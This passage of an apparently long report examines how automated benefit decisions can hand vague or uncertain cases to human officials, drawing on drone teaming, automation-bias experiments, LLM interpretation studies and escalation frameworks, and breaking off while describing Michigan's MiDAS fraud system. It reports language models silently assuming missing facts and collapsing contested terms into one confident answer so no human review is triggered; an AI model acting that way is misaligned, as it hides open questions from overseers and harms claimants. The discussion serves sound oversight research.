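| Monitor | Data about people as well as the system | Operators' workload and response times | Officials' open cases and time since a break |
| Analyse | Live views and a history that people can examine | A chart of each drone's current task | A record of what the program checked and when |
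| Plan | People can change plans, and the system can change how it contacts them | Different alerts when operators respond slowly | Several questions about one claimant in a single message |
| Execute | Both sides act, and the system asks for help when it is unsure | A person confirms or rejects a sighting | An official decides whether there was good cause |
| Knowledge | Models of how people and the system interact | Rules for ranking alerts | A list of who may settle each flagged term |

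The drones calculate two scores for each object their cameras detect. The confidence score is the probability that the drone has classified the object correctly. The reliability score reflects doubts about that probability, for example because the image is noisy or unlike the training data. Both scores influence whether the drone requests human help. In the earlier example of the faulty booking app, a separate reliability score could have led the program to send its high-confidence refusals to an official.

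Too many requests for help would overwhelm the operators, so the control station ranks its alerts. It always displays the essential ones and adds the others in order of priority until the number on screen reaches a set maximum. In a benefit office, an alert about a payment that will stop tomorrow is essential, while one about a routine income check that found nothing wrong needn't appear.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues also warn that a person and a machine can keep overriding each other. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, software that had misjudged the angle of the plane kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest detecting such cycles and limiting the machine's autonomy until a person restores it. The same conflict could happen more slowly in the benefit program. An official accepts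 the parent's reason on Monday, the nightly run applies the strict reading again, and the payment stops on Tuesday. An official's decision on a flagged term should therefore bind the program until an official changes it or new facts arrive.

The researchers drew all six worked examples from their own drone system, and they acknowledge that other domains may need different forms of teamwork. The examples show how engineers can include people in the decision process, but they don't measure whether the resulting teams make better decisions.

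### When an early warning helps

An operator who has to drop one task for another may not understand the new one in time. In the operator model of Cámara and colleagues, training and stress determine the chance of success. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) adds preparation to this, with a system that can send a notice before a task arrives so that the operator understands the context before starting work. Its model includes the operator's training, the possibility that the operator ignores the notice, and the state of the system and its surroundings. A probabilistic planner then determines when a notice would help the system meet its goals and what form it should take. The paper illustrates the approach with a scenario in which people and robots deliver goods together.

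A simplified calculation shows when a notice is worth sending. Let q be the chance that the announced case really arrives, r the chance that the official reads the notice, G the gain from being prepared, and C the cost of the interruption. The agency should send the notice if

q × r × G > C.

Suppose the agency is waiting for a claimant's payslip. There is a 70% chance that the income will be under 1,000, in which case an official must decide whether there was good cause. Preparation would cut the official's error rate from 15% to 11%, which is worth 40 if an error costs 1,000. If officials read a share r = 0.6 of notices, the expected gain from sending one is 0.7 × 0.6 × 40 = 16.8. The notice is therefore worth sending if the concentration lost to it is valued at 10, but not if it is valued at 20. If many announced cases never arrive, officials will start to ignore the notices, r will fall,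 and even the useful ones will no longer be worth sending.

Early warnings are less useful in a benefit office than in a warehouse, because officials can usually finish one file before they open the next. Early warnings help more when a case takes time to prepare, for example when the official must first call the claimant at an agreed hour or get medical advice.

*Timing the Message* (2025) accounts for how long a message takes to deliver and how long a person takes to react. Its notifier tends to send short messages when a matter is urgent and more informative ones when there is time. It can also put the instruction first, so that the person can act before the message ends. In a cooking task, the message "Go down, all stations occupied" starts at time 0. By time 2 the cook is moving, and by time 5 the rest of the message has supplied context for later choices. A hand-over to an official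 is less urgent but can follow the same order, with the question at the top and the background below.

### Better action against delay

Explanations involve a similar trade-off. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a news website that attackers may flood with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. An operator who understands the reason for the software's planned response can act more effectively, but explaining it delays the response. The paper's model therefore includes an explanation in the plan only if it raises the expected utility. According to CPS-VO's *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2020), a summary of the same project, whether to explain depends on the operator's capability and the burden of producing the explanation. The summary lists bad judgement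 by the operator as another possible drawback.

SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* reports that the researchers later evaluated a version of the framework on an industrial control system. This version describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost. The team also built a tool that lets operators ask "why", "why not" and "what if" about other courses of action, and used statistical methods to find the few factors that influenced a choice of plan. An explanation can then leave out the rest. For the benefit rule, the every-reading test already finds the factors that matter, because it identifies the terms whose reading changes the result.

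Every minute of delay harms the website, whereas the agency usually has time for an official to read an explanation. If reading one adds 10 to a review that costs 40, and a wrong decision costs 1,000, the explanation covers its cost by preventing one error in 100 cases. The agency's greater concern is that an explanation could lead to a bad judgement. A fluent account of why the parent probably had good cause could distract an official from noticing that the note about the child has no date.

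User studies mostly measure whether an explanation is clear. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested COMPASS, a proof-of-concept system that uses language models to explain task plans and adapts the explanations while it runs. In two industrial systems, the adaptive explanations improved users' understanding. But an official can understand why the program leans towards a refusal and still be wrong to agree with it.

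*History-aware explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, Garcia-Dominguez and colleagues, 2022) adds a database of the system's history to the MAPE-K loop. The system draws explanations from this history, and people can respond by changing how it behaves. The evidence is a network-management case and the opinion of one expert. For the agency, the history is more important than the two-way communication. An official who can see that the program wrote to the claimant twice and received no answer will interpret the thin file differently from one who sees only that it is thin.

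### What the official should receive

The hand-over should let the official find the open question within seconds and check the evidence without searching the whole file. For the parent, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the parent have good cause for missing the interview? |
| Why it matters | Recorded income is 960, so the result depends on this question |
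| Competing readings | Strict: loses the benefit. Middle and wide: keeps it |
| Fact that divides the readings | The child was ill, not the claimant |
| Facts still missing | How ill the child was, and whether anyone else could have looked after the child |
| Past rulings | None on a child's illness; facts and reasons from the closest rulings on other absences |
| Confidence in the facts | 0.9 that the child was ill and 0.95 that the income is under 1,000 |
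| Steps so far | Dates of letters, calls and replies |
| Deadline | Date, and what happens to the payment until then |

The table omits the 0.71 that the program calculated for the whole case, because an official could mistake it for evidence about the child. The two confidence figures in the table concern facts that the official can check. The closest rulings should include some that favoured the claimant and some that didn't, if both exist, since a program that retrieved only one kind would implicitly recommend an answer.

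The form needs space for facts that the program didn't collect. HIIG, a German research institute, describes lending decisions in which risk analysts review unclear cases and can consider things an algorithm overlooks, such as a sudden change in income because of parental benefits, or property that could serve as collateral. A drone operator who can only confirm or reject a sighting doesn't need this space, but an official who learns by phone that the interview letter arrived a day late does, because that fact could settle the case without any decision about sick children.

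### Whether reviewers correct automated advice

Reviewers can err by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both.

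In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants in the experiment. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

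Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either the fair or the generic model. The screen showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
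| Gender | Favoured women | No clear bias | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias remained | Favoured Germans |

The advice had a weak effect on individual choices. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, the professionals followed them only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Because they often didn't follow it, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

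The generic model still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Reviewers can reject most of a model's advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of choices. The warning about discrimination didn't help either, since the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, so the advice added a second source of bias without removing the first.

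The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both descriptions fit the data, because the advice had a weak influence that was about equal for the two models.

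The grades came without a measure of confidence, so the experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty makes reviewers more careful. It also reduced each applicant to six characteristics, which gave the professionals little chance to use the skill they valued most in themselves, judging an applicant's particular situation. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they were better at this than AI. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The most awkward finding for anyone who relies on human oversight is that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

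A newer American experiment gives clearer evidence of automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations, with help from simulated AI models that preferred applicants of a particular race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices reflected the models' bias. The bias was 13% lower when participants first took an implicit association test, which is designed to reveal unconscious bias. This is some evidence that preparation can improve a review, although most of the bias remained.

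The results may differ from those of the European study because the tasks, participants or incentives were different. In both studies, bias in the advice carried over into the final decisions, and the results suggest that changing the conditions of a review can help. Changing the advice itself was most effective in the European experiment, where the fair model removed the gender bias that professionals showed when they decided alone. An agency should therefore correct the program before relying on officials to catch the program's mistakes.

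Officials may also rely on advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal directly with citizens, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Such officials would protect people least where the program's recommendations match their own usual decisions. If both the program and the office have always refused parents of sick children, a reviewer will probably confirm the refusal.

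### Whether to show the system's answer first

A program that hands over a case because its readings conflict has no single answer to show. It could still display a prediction, such as a 75% chance that an official would find good cause. The prediction might save time and warn an official whose view is unusual. But it could also lead the official to follow the office's past practice instead of their own judgement, which the agency was trying to avoid by handing over the case.

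A better order is for officials to read the facts and the competing interpretations, then record a provisional decision with a one-sentence reason before seeing how colleagues decided similar cases. They can still change their minds, and the record will show what changed them. But people become attached to a first answer, and if officials trust advice mainly when it agrees with them, as the study of street-level bureaucrats suggests, they may dismiss a useful challenge. The screen showing colleagues' decisions should therefore start with a specific fact or ruling that the official's reason doesn't address, because a ruling with similar facts is harder to dismiss than a statement that most colleagues disagree.

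This order matters less for arithmetic. If the program has added up four payslips, the official may as well see the total at once, because anyone can check it in a minute. The Joint Research Centre displayed its grades alongside the applicants' details, so its results can't show which order works best, and the agency would have to test that itself.

For vague terms, such a test seems to have no correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. For example, an AI system's provider and the company that uses it might interpret fairness in hiring differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

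An agency can measure whether a prediction sways its officials as a group by giving the same 100 files to two randomly chosen groups of officials and showing the prediction to only one group. Suppose the program predicts good cause in every file. If officials who don't see the prediction accept 60 of the reasons and those who do accept 75, the prediction has changed decisions, whatever the right answers are. The comparison can't establish whether the prediction swayed the official in any one claimant's case, so a claimant who suspected this would need other evidence. But a difference like this would give the agency a good reason to hide the prediction until officials have recorded a first view.

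### When nobody answers in time

Because a drone can't wait indefinitely for a reply, the procedure that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe gives a person a set period to confirm or reject a doubtful sighting. If the person doesn't reply in time, the system logs the failure to respond, and responsibility returns to the drone, which is left with a sighting it had classified as too unreliable to act on alone.

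A reviewer's failure to respond does less damage in the industrial sensor network, where the software adds a node by itself and an operator can rearrange the devices later. In the parent's case, any default decision affects someone who may depend on the money.

| If no official answers by the deadline | Effect on the parent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The program issues its most probable answer | Keeps the benefit | The program settles the term that caused the hand-over |
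| The program refuses | Loses the benefit | Nobody has considered the reason |
| The case stays in the queue and payment stops | Loses the money for now | The delay works like a refusal |
| Another official receives the case | Waits longer | The whole office may be overloaded |
| Payment continues until someone decides | Keeps the benefit for now | Some recipients will not be entitled |

Suppose the agency hands over 2,000 cases a year and 5% pass the deadline. If 70 of those 100 claimants have good cause, automatic refusal wrongs 70 people. At the earlier figure of 1,000 per wrong refusal, the loss is 70,000. Continuing to pay everyone means 30 wrong payments at 200 each, a loss of 6,000. Paying remains the cheaper default unless fewer than one in six of these claimants have good cause.

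Sending late cases to a second official also helps, but less than it seems, because two officials are likely to miss deadlines in the same weeks, during holidays, illness or a surge of claims. If each missed 5% of deadlines independently, both would miss the deadline in only five of the 2,000 cases, but the actual number is likely to be higher. The agency can use both measures, so that payment continues while the case moves to someone else. It should treat missed deadlines as a sign of too few staff before it blames individuals. The drone system's label for the event, a human failure to respond, would encourage blaming individuals first.

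Continued payment can harm claimants too. If an official decides after three months that there was no good cause, the agency may demand the money back from someone who has already spent it on rent. An agency that wants the default to protect claimants should not recover payments made only because its staff were late. First-time applicants need a different rule because they have no payment to continue. An open-ended wait has the same effect on them as a refusal, but gives them no decision to appeal, so the agency could make a provisional payment after a fixed time.

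Some systems treat silence as consent. The program announces a decision, which takes effect unless someone objects within a day, much like the human-on-the-loop drone, whose delivery goes ahead unless someone cancels it. This approach is reasonable when the decision is to keep paying. When the decision is a refusal that depends on a flagged term, the agency should require an official to decide actively and give a reason, because otherwise an absent official would count as having agreed.

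Claimants may also fail to reply. The program might send the parent a letter asking for more detail about the child's illness, then treat the lack of a reply as proof that there was no good cause. But the letter may have gone to an old address, or the parent may have spent the week in hospital with the child. Before the program records any finding, the agency should try a second channel, such as a phone call. If that fails too, an official has to decide whether the parent had a good reason for not replying, which is as vague a question as the one in the letter.

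## Language models that interpret vague terms

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, could read the parent's note and decide by itself whether the parent had good cause, which rule-based code can't do. Rule-based code needs a value for "good cause", and if nobody supplies one, a programmer who looks for the gap can find it. A language model might instead supply the value itself, replying that a child's sudden illness is generally a valid reason for missing an appointment, so the parent qualifies. The reply is plausible and doesn't mention that a stricter reading exists. If the decision system stores only the "yes", every condition in the rule has a value and nothing triggers a hand-over.

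### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) named this problem "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a language model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about such a term and justify their reading. The definition covers both vague and ambiguous terms, but not words that have only one sensible meaning in context.

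In one example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of having staff review each book. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that.

People also decide what vague terms mean all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because they are cheap to use and always available, so one model's tendency spreads across a huge number of questions. Users also tend to accept a model's output as the answer, whereas they might only consider a colleague's view. A court's or agency's interpretation usually has a known author and can be challenged through a set procedure. A claimant could still appeal against a model's decision, but no official could explain to the tribunal why the parent's reason fell short.

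The paper sorts the risks into three levels. The last column applies them to the benefit agency.

| Level | Risks | In the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|
| Process | People stop deliberating, lose skills, and lose their say over what a term means | New officials never learn to judge reasons for absence, and the model's developer in effect draws the line |
| Output | Alternative readings and borderline cases disappear, and a value judgement looks like a fact | The official sees "good cause: yes" and no strict reading |
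| Ecosystem | Early readings harden, models all give the same reading or split users into groups, and people tolerate doubt less | The model's first decisions become the examples for later ones |

The paper only briefly discusses how early interpretations become fixed, and the problem deserves more attention. A court can decide a case narrowly, or decline to decide it until the wider argument has matured. A model that handles thousands of claims a year will do neither unless someone designs it to. If the agency then stored the model's decisions as past rulings, the absence of rulings on sick children would soon look like settled practice.

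In *Snell*, an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because the dispute depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Most critics of judges who consult language models worry about reliability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object instead that even a perfectly reliable model could not find the one correct answer if there isn't one.

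They propose remedies at four points:

- Training could reward a model for listing several readings, asking a question or declining to answer.
- Organisations could stop demanding a single label. In one content-moderation design they describe, a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and the system sends the post to the policy's human authors if the verdicts differ.
- Screens could show rival readings side by side, with a short reason for each.
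- Where a request leaves details open, the system could display the choices that the model would otherwise make from habit.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic". They did not measure how often ambiguity collapse happens or test the remedies, and some of their examples are single incidents, such as a tutoring chatbot that gave one fixed meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. They also accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. Experiments are needed to find out whether models' readings are stable and whether they resemble people's.

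### Nine wordings of the same question

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, each in nine wordings. Every scenario depends on the meaning of a term, such as whether a navigation device is a car "accessory". Some wordings differed only slightly, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

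Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict on every scenario when asked the question in its simplest form, which suggests that the facts made no difference. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but its verdicts matched under at least eight of the nine wordings for only 68 of the 138 scenarios.

Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance". Four of the nine wordings accounted for 67% of the verdicts that differed from a model's own majority verdict. Even without those four, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

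A benefit agency would pick one wording and keep it, so claimants would not see any inconsistency. But a programmer's choice between two harmless-looking sentences could still determine who has good cause, much as the choice of a curve determines what "as early as possible" means. The choice of sentence would be even harder to notice.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios, about 30 per scenario. GPT-4 with the simplest wording matched people best. Its output explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With the best cut-off, it matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, while answering "covered" every time would have matched in 61%. The 83% is generous because the researchers set the cut-off using the same human answers. In one scenario that GPT-4 got wrong, an artist's bathtub cracked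 and the paint in it leaked through the floor. Only 17% of people thought a policy on water damage covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

These models are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly ones with little training beyond the basics. Larger models matched people better, so current ones probably match them more closely. The law leaves the judgement of "good cause" to officials and tribunals, however, so ordinary speakers are not quite the right standard for that term.

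Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models repeatedly. The models gave conflicting answers to 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. If each model's instability had been independent of the others', about 11 or 12 questions would have been unstable for all three, but 24 were. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for any model, though most of the instability was specific to individual models.

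### Five models and 56 rules

Disagreement between models is easier to study at scale when the rules govern AI systems. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) takes 56 principles from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude and rephrases each as a rule, such as "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Five models with downloadable weights then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations, drawn from a set of 5,000, complied with the rules.

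For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including the one about humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

These figures sound worse than they are. If each of five models independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in half of all conversations. Many of the conversations were probably also unrelated to the rule. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet shows neither a desire to benefit humanity nor the lack of one, so the models may have differed only on how to treat an irrelevant rule. A 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues cite, measured agreement more directly and found that different interpreters of the same written principles agreed 73% of the time.

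He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from American courts' methods. These included a narrow strategy that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models usually disagreed most, or nearly most, without such instructions.

Without guidance on interpretation, all five models tended towards broad readings on average. That would help the parent, because a broad reading of "good cause" includes a child's illness. But a broad reading of "misconduct" would deny benefits to dismissed workers. An agency can't assume that a model will read other terms in claimants' favor just because it did so with one.

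The other method was to rewrite the rules. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, and the researchers scored the disagreement from 0 (all verdicts the same) to 1 (an even split). Software then proposed new wordings until the score fell. The scores for the five rules they worked on fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

The new wordings can change what a rule requires. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" torture, and the score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The rewrite achieved agreement by turning a duty to act into a ban. A cake recipe complies with the new rule but does nothing to discourage torture. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that a quick human check can miss such changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that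 greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise this work for treating disagreement as noise. Reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity, so even if all five models had agreed, the verdict would still have reflected someone's moral choice, and that choice would have been harder to see. A company can rewrite its own principles to get consistent behaviour, but a benefit agency can't rewrite a statute.

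He and colleagues looked for conversations with a score of at least 0.9, which for 12 yes-or-no verdicts means that at least four differed from the rest. They used these cases in training to remove the disagreement. An agency could use the same method to find such cases and send them to officials instead. This is the every-reading test, with a language model applying each reading to the facts.

### Interpretations drawn from court rulings

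A model may do better if it works from rulings as well as its training. The system in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* extracts reasons from judgments and uses them to write an explanation of the vague concept, with examples of where it does and doesn't apply and guidance on the use of discretion. The researchers tested the system on 16 concepts in Chinese law. They gave a model the facts of new cases, about 166 per concept, and had it predict whether the concept applied.

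| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The facts and the law only | 71.4% |
| An explanation by legal professionals | 72.1% |
| An explanation that a model wrote without rulings | 72.4% |
| An explanation that a model wrote from rulings | 75.0% |

The concept applied in about two-thirds of the test cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored around 67%. Against that baseline, 75% is a modest result, though the rulings clearly helped. In one case, a man had stolen from a flat where the victim sold sex. Chinese law punishes theft more severely if it is from a "dwelling". The model classed the flat as a dwelling when it had no explanation of the term, but with the explanation drawn from rulings it reached the court's conclusion that the flat was a place of business and not of family life.

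Two qualified lawyers also rated the explanations from 1 to 10. Those written from rulings scored lower than legal professionals' texts for accuracy (7.18 versus 7.68) but higher for comprehensiveness (7.15 versus 6.12). A model can read hundreds of rulings on one word, which few people have time to do.

Removing the example cases hurt the predictions more than removing any other part of the explanation. This suits the agency because an official can check an example against the ruling it came from. It also suggests that the method would fail where there are no rulings to draw examples from. There are none yet on whether a child's illness counts as "good cause", and an official reading a fluent explanation of the term could easily miss that.

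### The case for using models

Supporters of using language models in legal interpretation argue that judges who rely on dictionaries are not neutral either, because they can choose which dictionary to use. They say a model trained on a very wide range of writing might better reflect how most people use a word. It would also be cheap and leave less room for one judge's preferences.

Consistency is a serious advantage for claimants. In the earlier example, two officials picked at random would disagree about the feverish child 32% of the time. A model with fixed wording and settings could decide two identical files differently far less often. Consistency is worth having after someone with authority has chosen the reading, but it makes a bad choice much more damaging. A strict official affects only their own cases, whereas a strict model would refuse every parent of a sick child in the country.

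I think the better argument is that models can widen the range of readings people consider. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* describes a technique called tree of thoughts, in which a model develops several interpretations in parallel, then weighs and merges them. An agency could use only the first step, because merging the interpretations would produce a single answer again. For the parent, the model could write the best case for each of the strict, middle and wide readings, and attach the closest ruling to each.

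A model might also suggest a reading that the agency's list lacks. Adding a reading can only increase the number of cases handed to officials, but someone with the authority to interpret the rule should still approve the list. Otherwise, officials will spend time on readings that no tribunal would take seriously.

### Signals of doubt

The agency would need fewer flags if a model could detect open questions by itself. Several signals are available, but none measures vagueness directly.

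| Signal | How the agency gets it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Ask the model for a number, or read the probability it gives to "yes" | It is often too high, and the scale differs between models |
| Disagreement between samples | Ask the same question many times | The samples share one model's habits |
| Disagreement between wordings | Rephrase the question or the rule | The model may only have stumbled over a negation |
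| Disagreement between models | Ask several models | They may have learned from much the same text |

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* explains why poor confidence scores matter in law. When the evidence is too weak to prove a fact, a court applies the burden of proof, which determines who loses. A decision-maker must first notice that the evidence is too weak, but language models often express high certainty in wrong answers. Models also differ in the range of probabilities they produce. In the insurance test, one model's probabilities for "covered" stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6 while GPT-4's ran from 0 to 1, so the same threshold for handing cases to a human could not have worked for both. Purushothama and colleagues declined to treat these probabilities as confidence.

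*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested common measures of uncertainty on questions where the uncertainty had different sources. When a question was ambiguous, the models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. Measured uncertainty was even lower than for answers that were simply wrong. When a question had several correct answers, measured uncertainty was high, although the model might have known all of them.

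This is nearly the opposite of what the agency needs. The question "Did this parent have good cause?" could produce low uncertainty even though the law leaves the matter open. Uncertainty could be high for "Name a good cause for missing an interview", which almost any official could answer.

Agreement between samples is especially easy to mistake for agreement between people. Suppose the agency asks a model about the parent 20 times and gets 19 answers of "yes". If the program treated these as 20 observations and applied the counting formula from subjective logic, it would get a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.09. But the 20 answers come from one model reading one file. If most of the text it learned from treats a sick child as a fair excuse, it will keep answering "yes" even if officials are evenly split. The 95% measures how consistently the model answers, not the share of officials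 who would agree or the chance that a tribunal would.

Adding other models helps somewhat because their tendencies differ. The 24 questions on which all three models gave unstable answers suggest that those tendencies also overlap. Agreement between models is therefore only weak evidence that a term is clear, though disagreement is a reason to look more closely. An agency can hand an unflagged case to an operator when the models disagree, but it should never remove a flag because they agree.

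*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to compare a model's conflicting answers and classify the cause as an unclear question, missing knowledge, or both. When the researchers clarified questions that the second model had labelled ambiguous, uncertainty fell sharply, which suggests that the labels were informative. This would help with "monthly income", where someone can specify before or after tax. It would help less with "good cause", since a clarification precise enough to remove the doubt would decide the case. The method also requires the model's answers to conflict.

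### Asking for what is missing

Sometimes a system in doubt should ask the claimant a question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) looks at people who use language models without a lawyer and may not know which facts matter. It cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed the missing details and answered in 41.1% of cases. Missing details also lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The paper also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

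The parent's note might not mention whether anyone else could have looked after the child. A model would find good cause if it assumed that nobody could, but not if it assumed that a grandparent was at home, and its answer might not state which assumption it made.

Colorado's unemployment insurance system offers a more reliable approach than waiting for a model's output to indicate uncertainty. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), the state keeps a detailed guide for the officials who decide claims. It specifies which facts they must establish for each condition, how to weigh conflicting accounts and when to request more information. If an employer dismissed someone for misconduct, for example, the official has to consider how serious the conduct was, whether it was intentional and what the employer's policies were.

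Software can compare a file with a list of required facts and request any that are missing, however confident the model is. But even when the file is complete, someone still has to judge whether the conduct was serious enough.

### Passing the question to a person

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose a way to keep track of doubts when several language models share a task. Each doubt gets its own record, which moves through up to six states:

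1. Detected: the system has noticed conflicting, incomplete or unclear information.
2. Characterised: the record now includes the type of doubt, its severity, the evidence and the risk.
3. Mitigated: the system is gathering data, checking results or getting a second opinion.
4. Resolved: the evidence has reduced the risk enough to continue.
5. Escalated: the risk is still too high, and a person or a higher-level program takes over the decision.
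6. Expired: a decision has gone ahead despite the remaining doubt, and the record is linked to it.

Each record also lists the doubts it depends on and those it affects. This is useful when one model summarises a file for another. If the summary of the parent's file left out the neighbour's offer to help, the model that assessed good cause could not detect the omission, but an official could trace it back through the linked records. When the system calls a person, it has to show the unresolved doubts, the evidence on both sides, its assumptions and the likely consequences, instead of just asking for approval.

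The sequence suits missing facts better than vague terms. It sends every doubt through mitigation before a person sees it, but more data can't settle a borderline case of good cause. Such a doubt should go straight from "characterised" to "escalated". The agency should also bar the program from issuing a refusal when such a doubt is marked "expired", so that the program can't record the doubt and refuse anyway.

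Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with software that helps doctors interpret heart ultrasound scans. In one of their examples, a general triage program might treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric program might treat it as normal for a newborn. They say the framework improves reliability and makes faults easier to diagnose, but they report no measurements.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) deals with how cases are handed to a person. In many systems, each program has its own approval steps, so the rules for involving people differ between programs. Cheng and Cheng move human review into a separate component that all programs share.

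| Question | What the component determines | For a flagged "good cause" |
|---|---|---|
| When? | The conditions that require a person | The permitted readings give different results |
| Who? | The person with the right role and expertise | An official with authority over the claim, not whoever is free |
| What? | Whether the person approves, corrects, adds information or only monitors | The official decides and gives a reason |
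| Where? | The channel, such as email, a messaging app or a dashboard | The case system, where the whole file is available |

A program that reaches a decision point sends the component a request with the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The component checks whether the case needs a person, finds the right one and returns the decision, along with a record of whether a person or software made it. The program can check for the answer at intervals or receive it automatically.

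A fluent answer can't override these conditions because they are kept outside the language model. But the component acts only on requests it receives. If the agency relied on the model to recognise a decision point, ambiguity collapse would happen one step earlier and no request would be sent. Ordinary code should therefore send the request whenever the result depends on a flagged term, whatever the model's answer.

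Cheng and Cheng also suggest that the system could learn from the reviews and might safely automate the kinds of action that people keep approving. This is sensible for routine payments, but for a vague term, 100 approvals in a row could mean either that officials agree with the model's interpretation or that they have stopped questioning it. Hiding the model's answer from some officials, as in the earlier test of predictions, would show which explanation is right. Cheng and Cheng describe an architecture but report no test of it, so how often reviewers using their design would approve actions without questioning them is unknown.

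## How far these methods suit decisions about people's rights

Most methods for deciding whether software or a human operator should handle a case come from work on servers, sensors and robots. Michigan's unemployment agency used much simpler automation to decide whether people had committed fraud. Court and agency documents about what went wrong help show which engineering assumptions still hold when a mistake costs someone their wages.

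### How Michigan's software found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to investigate people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* sets out the process:

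1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, it divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.
2. If someone seemed to have earned money while drawing benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire.
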